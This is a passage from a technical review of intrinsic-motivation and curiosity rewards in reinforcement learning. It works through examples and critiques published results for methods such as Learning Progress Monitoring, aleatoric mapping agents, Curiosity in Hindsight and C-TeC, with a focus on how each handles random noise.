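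Schmidhuber later recast this idea as compression progress. A model that predicts well also compresses well, because a code can give short descriptions to the observations the model expects. The reward is the number of bits by which an improved model shortens the description of the agent's whole history. Suppose the bent coin lands heads 750 times in 1,000 flips. A model that assumes a fair coin needs 1,000 bits to describe the flips, and a model that has learned the bias needs about 811, so the improvement earns about 189 bits. The tile with eight equally likely symbols needs 3 bits per look even under the best possible code, so no model can shorten the description further. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) describe their survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, as in line with this idea.

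The size of the improvement depends on which observations the agent uses to compare the old model with the new one. For a coin of unknown bias, after n flips:

| Quantity | Approximate size | After 100 flips | After 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the flip the model has just learned from | 1/n nats | 0.014 bits | 0.00014 bits |
| Improvement on the whole history | 1/(2n) nats | 0.007 bits | 0.00007 bits |
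| Improvement on a new flip | 1/(2n²) nats | 0.00007 bits | 0.000000007 bits |
| Information gain | 1/(2n) nats | 0.007 bits | 0.00007 bits |

All four rewards shrink to zero, so the agent eventually stops seeking the coin whichever one it uses. Compression progress, which uses the whole history, matches information gain in this case.

An exact Bayesian agent's improvement on the percept it has just learned from is always at least as large as its information gain. The information gain is the divergence of the new weights from the old, which equals the average of log ν(e) under the new weights, minus log ξ(e). The improvement is the logarithm of the average of ν(e) under the new weights, minus log ξ(e), and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Both are zero if all the hypotheses assign the percept the same probability.

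A reward for better predictions of new observations can miss a lot of learning. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of certain switches are up, and the agent doesn't know which of 20 switches count. There are 2²⁰ possible rules. Each random setting of the switches teaches an ideal agent almost one bit at first, and slightly more than 20 settings usually reveal the rule. After ten settings, the agent has learned about half of what there is to know, but it can predict the lamp for only about one setting in 1,024. It would have received almost no reward, just as it would from watching a fair coin, and it might leave too early.

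Slow learning causes a similar difficulty, because the improvement from one update to the next may be too small to distinguish from chance. In 2020, Kuno Kim and colleagues addressed this with a reward called γ-Progress, which compares the current model with a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. If the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current weights at each update, it lags about 100 updates behind, so a steady improvement of 0.001 per update produces a difference of roughly 0.1. The designer has to choose a lag long enough to detect slow progress, but the longer the lag, the longer the agent keeps earning reward from a place after it has stopped learning there.

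### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid keeping an old model by training a second network to predict the old model's error. Their method is called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). At each step, the agent computes its reward as follows:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The agent compares the prediction with what arrives and takes the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
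3. The error model predicts g, the average log error that the previous version of the dynamics model made in such a situation.
4. The intrinsic reward is g − ε.

If g is −2.0 and ε is −2.5, the reward is 0.5, meaning the error has fallen by about 39%. The agent stores each ε in a short queue, which holds 100 or 128 entries in the main experiments, and receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. Both networks update at regular intervals. The error model trains on errors from before the latest update, so it stays one version behind.

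On static, the dynamics model's error stays near a fixed level. The error model learns that level, so the rewards average about zero. The logarithm also removes the dependence on units that squared error has, because multiplying the signal by 255 adds the same constant to g and ε.

However, with the logarithm, equal proportional reductions in error give equal rewards. Halving the error gives ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.000002 to 0.000001. An agent could therefore get as much reward from refining its predictions of a familiar corridor as from learning a new one, for as long as training keeps reducing the error.

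The reward on noise averages zero, but individual rewards fluctuate because one random observation may lie closer to the prediction than another. The log squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 for a single Gaussian number and about 0.014 for an image with 10,000 independent noisy pixels. Suppose the model has had ten readings of a source with an unknown average, and its next update brings a true improvement of about 0.01. The agent would have to average roughly 49,000 rewards from the single number before the standard error fell below that improvement, compared with two from the image. LPM should therefore work better with images than with short lists of numbers. Testing the old and new models on the same observation would cancel most of the fluctuation, but the agent would then have to keep the old model.

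The short queue also limits the error model to recent experience. When the agent enters a new room, g is extrapolated from the places it has just left. If those places were easy to predict, g is low and ε is high, so the first rewards are negative whether the room holds static or something learnable. The rewards turn positive only when the dynamics model begins to improve faster than the error model predicts.

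### The claimed link to information gain

Hou and colleagues describe LPM's reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but they prove only that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant c and that, under an extra condition on the likelihood, one is zero exactly when the other is. In the Gaussian case, c is half the number of data points. These results don't rule out a higher reward where the information gain is lower.

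In this example, there are two hypotheses and c is 1. In case A, the hypotheses have equal weight, and the better one's mean squared error is 10,000 times smaller than the other's. In case B, the better one starts with a weight of 0.1, and its mean squared error is 100 times smaller than the other's.

| Case | Reward in the theorem | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.61 | 0.69 nats |
| B | 4.14 | 1.84 nats |

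The reward ranks A first, while the information gain ranks B first.

The theorem also compares models on the data that the new model has just learned from, whereas the algorithm uses a new observation that the dynamics model has not yet trained on. As in the coin example, improvement on new observations can fall much faster than information gain, so even the lower bound may not hold for the agent's reward.

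A second theorem is meant to show why the algorithm needs the old model's average error. The paper argues that if the reward used the error of one earlier model, it could be negative while the agent gained information. The proof requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the new one. But the paper recommends taking the best-fitting model as the new one, so no earlier model can fit better. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, because the reward is zero if the earlier model happens to be the best-fitting one, even though the agent may have gained information.

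### How LPM performed

The first experiment repeated the random-digit test that Pathak and colleagues had used for ensembles. This test measures only the rewards. LPM's reward was similar for predictable and random digits from the start and fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. EDT, which rewards an agent for being far from the situations it remembers from the same episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

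In the three-room maze, LPM visited 1,434 places when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle produced random photographs, the best result in each condition. The paper reports that LPM also led in the clean maze, but its figures show EDT first there with 1,276 places. LPM's average of 1,348 over the three conditions implies that it visited about 1,269 in the clean maze. LPM thus visited more places with the noisy wall than without it, which suggests that differences of 100 places or more may arise by chance.

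The MountainCar results show the percentage of positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EME, the last method in the table, rewards moves between states that are far apart according to a learned measure.

| Reward | Clean version | With the noise control | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
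| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |

LPM's score fell the least, but it started well below the other three. In the noisy version it leads the ensemble by 6 points, less than half the reported spread of its results (14.6 points). The table is stronger evidence that LPM tolerates noise than that it explores more than an ensemble.

The researchers also added two idle actions to several Atari games, each of which replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM was best in four of six comparisons. With the noisy actions, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The score of EME, the best method in the clean version of Space Invaders, fell to zero. The agents also received the game's own reward, which gave them a reason to leave the photographs.

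### Subtracting a predicted variance

The aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs for every value in the next observation. One output is the predicted value μ, and the other is the predicted variance σ². The agent subtracts the variance from the squared error:

reward = (x′ − μ)² − η · σ², summed over all the values.

Training adjusts both outputs to minimize (x′ − μ)² / σ² + λ · ln σ². A high predicted variance reduces the first term and increases the second, so the network gains by predicting a high variance only where its errors are large. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best variance, which is the average squared error divided by λ. On a fully learned source with noise variance s, the average reward is therefore

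s · (1 − η/λ).

The noise cancels exactly if η equals λ, but the main experiments did not use that setting. In Mario, η was 2 and λ was 1, which makes the average reward −s. In MiniGrid, a set of small room mazes, η was 1 and λ was 0.1, which makes the average reward −9s before the agent replaces negative rewards with zero. KL-KSA is indifferent to known noise, whereas these agents treat it as worth avoiding, or at least deduct far more than the noise from the reward.

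The tuning experiments in MiniGrid show how much this matters. They counted the new states that one of 16 parallel copies of the agent visited:

| η | λ | New states without noise | New states with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 3 |

With η and λ both at 1, where the noise should cancel out, it still stopped the agent almost completely. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict high variances. Replacing negative rewards with zero may also contribute, because it removes the negative fluctuations and keeps the positive ones. For one Gaussian number with variance s, this raises the average reward from zero to about 0.48s. With λ at 0.1, the predicted variance is ten times too large, and the average reward is only 0.003s. The agent was less sensitive to these settings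 in Mario, but a high λ still left it vulnerable to the noise.

With suitable settings, the AMA handled added noise well. In MiniGrid, an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The AMA explored almost as well as before, as did an agent that used ensemble disagreement, while agents that used plain prediction error or RND explored much less. In Mario and Space Invaders, with only intrinsic rewards, an extra action replaced the screen with random photographs, and the AMA did better than every rival, including the ensemble. With random pixels instead of photographs, the ensemble did considerably worse in Mario, which fits the concern that models can keep disagreeing about inputs that never repeat. Without added noise, RND and ICM both beat the version of the AMA that predicted pixels.

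The researchers also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random positions whenever the player's car leaves a maze and comes back. An ICM agent kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. An earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), reports that the agent's score rose as its coverage of the maze fell, because banks sometimes reappeared underneath the car. An agent can therefore score highly without exploring well. Subtracting a predicted variance from ICM's prediction error kept the agent from getting caught in the trap.

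The variance output trains on the total error, which the 2021 version divides into noise, bias and a part that varies with the data the model has received. A curious agent should seek the last of these. But if the model has been unable to reduce an error for some time, the variance output will come to predict that error whatever its cause. For example, before the network learns the rule for the lamp with 20 switches, its squared error is 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. The variance output learns to predict 0.25, and with η = λ = 1 the reward disappears before the network has found the rule. Training can also slow down in such places, because the loss divides the error by the predicted variance.

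Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in the unfamiliar states a curious agent seeks out. Hou and colleagues got weaker results from the method. In the random-digit test, its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and favoured the random digits until then. In MountainCar, its coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2% with the noise control. These results may partly reflect the tuning, since the method depends heavily on its settings.

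### Giving the model the random part of the outcome

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) starts from a bet on a hidden die. An agent that bets on six loses five times in six. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected squared error of its prediction is at least 5/36. After losing, the agent can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and if it knows the rules, it can work out the result from that. The error that remains once the agent knows the random part measures its ignorance of the rules.

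Their agent learns to extract the random part. A generator network receives the current observation, the action and the next observation, and produces a list of numbers, Z. A second network, the reconstructor, receives the current observation, the action and Z, and tries to reproduce the next observation. The intrinsic reward combines two terms:

- **Reconstruction error**, the squared difference between the reconstructor's output and the next observation.
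- **Invariance**, log( p(Z | observation, action) / p(Z) ), which measures how much Z reveals about the situation that produced it.

Without the invariance term, the generator could copy the next observation into Z. The reconstruction error would then be zero everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. Suppose two rooms are visited equally often and each has its own fixed view. A copied view has probability 1 given the room and 1/2 overall, so copying it adds one bit to the invariance term, and the agent still receives some reward. The die's number is independent of the bet, so copying it adds nothing to the term.

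Noise that the agent switches on is harder to handle, because Z must not reveal whether the television is on. The paper relies on a result that any random environment can be described as if it drew its random numbers in advance, independently of the agent's state and action. The static then exists at every step but affects the observation only when the television is on. At other times, the generator must fill Z with random numbers that look like the static.

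Jarrett and colleagues designed their reward to be an upper bound on the divergence between the true distribution and the agent's model, and to shrink to zero as the model improves. They added it to BYOL-Explore, an earlier curiosity method. With sticky actions, they report better exploration in difficult Atari games, including the best results to that date on Montezuma's Revenge. They also report no loss in performance on that game without sticky actions. Burda and colleagues' forward-model agent had become trapped between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge when sticky actions were used.

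The method replaces one hard learning problem with several. If Z holds too little of the randomness, the rest stays in the reconstruction error and the noise attracts the agent again. If Z also holds predictable information, the reconstruction error becomes too small, and the agent relies on the invariance term to compensate. Estimating that term requires more learned parameters, and all the networks train on whatever the agent has explored so far.

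### Comparing possible futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, don't predict the next observation at all. Their method, C-TeC, trains a network to distinguish the states that really followed a given state and action from states taken from elsewhere in the agent's stored experience. The reward is high when the network gives the real future a low score. If the network were perfect, the expected reward would be

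−KL( p(future state | state, action) ‖ p(future state) ),

where the second distribution covers all the future states in the stored experience.

Fresh static cancels out of this formula. Suppose a state consists of the agent's position and the picture on a screen there. If the environment draws each picture independently from a fixed distribution, then, given the position, the picture has the same probability in both distributions that the divergence compares, so the divergence depends only on the position. A real network can come close to this result by leaving the static out of its features, because the static doesn't help it recognize which future belongs to which past.

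Randomness that moves the agent doesn't cancel out of C-TeC's reward. Suppose the stored experience covers four rooms equally, and consider only the next step. A door that always leads to the same room has a divergence of 2 bits, so its reward is −2. A machine that sends the agent to one of the four rooms at random has a divergence of zero, so its reward is 0, the highest possible. The agent prefers the machine even after it knows the probabilities exactly. Mohamed and colleagues count it as an advantage that C-TeC's reward doesn't fall to zero in the long run, but this also means the reward doesn't measure how much the agent still has to learn.

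The researchers tested C-TeC's response to noise in a 256 × 256 grid with a region of random colours. The agent covered every state, and they found no sign that the noise made exploration worse. The region therefore did not trap the agent permanently, but an agent can reach full coverage even if it spends much of its time in the noise. The test included no other method, so it can't show whether the region would have trapped an agent that used prediction error. The noise also stayed in one part of the grid, so the test does not show how C-TeC would respond to a television that the agent can switch on anywhere.
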